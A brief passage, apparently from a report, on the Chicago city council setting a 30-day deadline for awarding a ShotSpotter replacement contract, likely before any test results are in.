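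On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If the city awards a contract by that deadline, it will probably do so before it has any test results.
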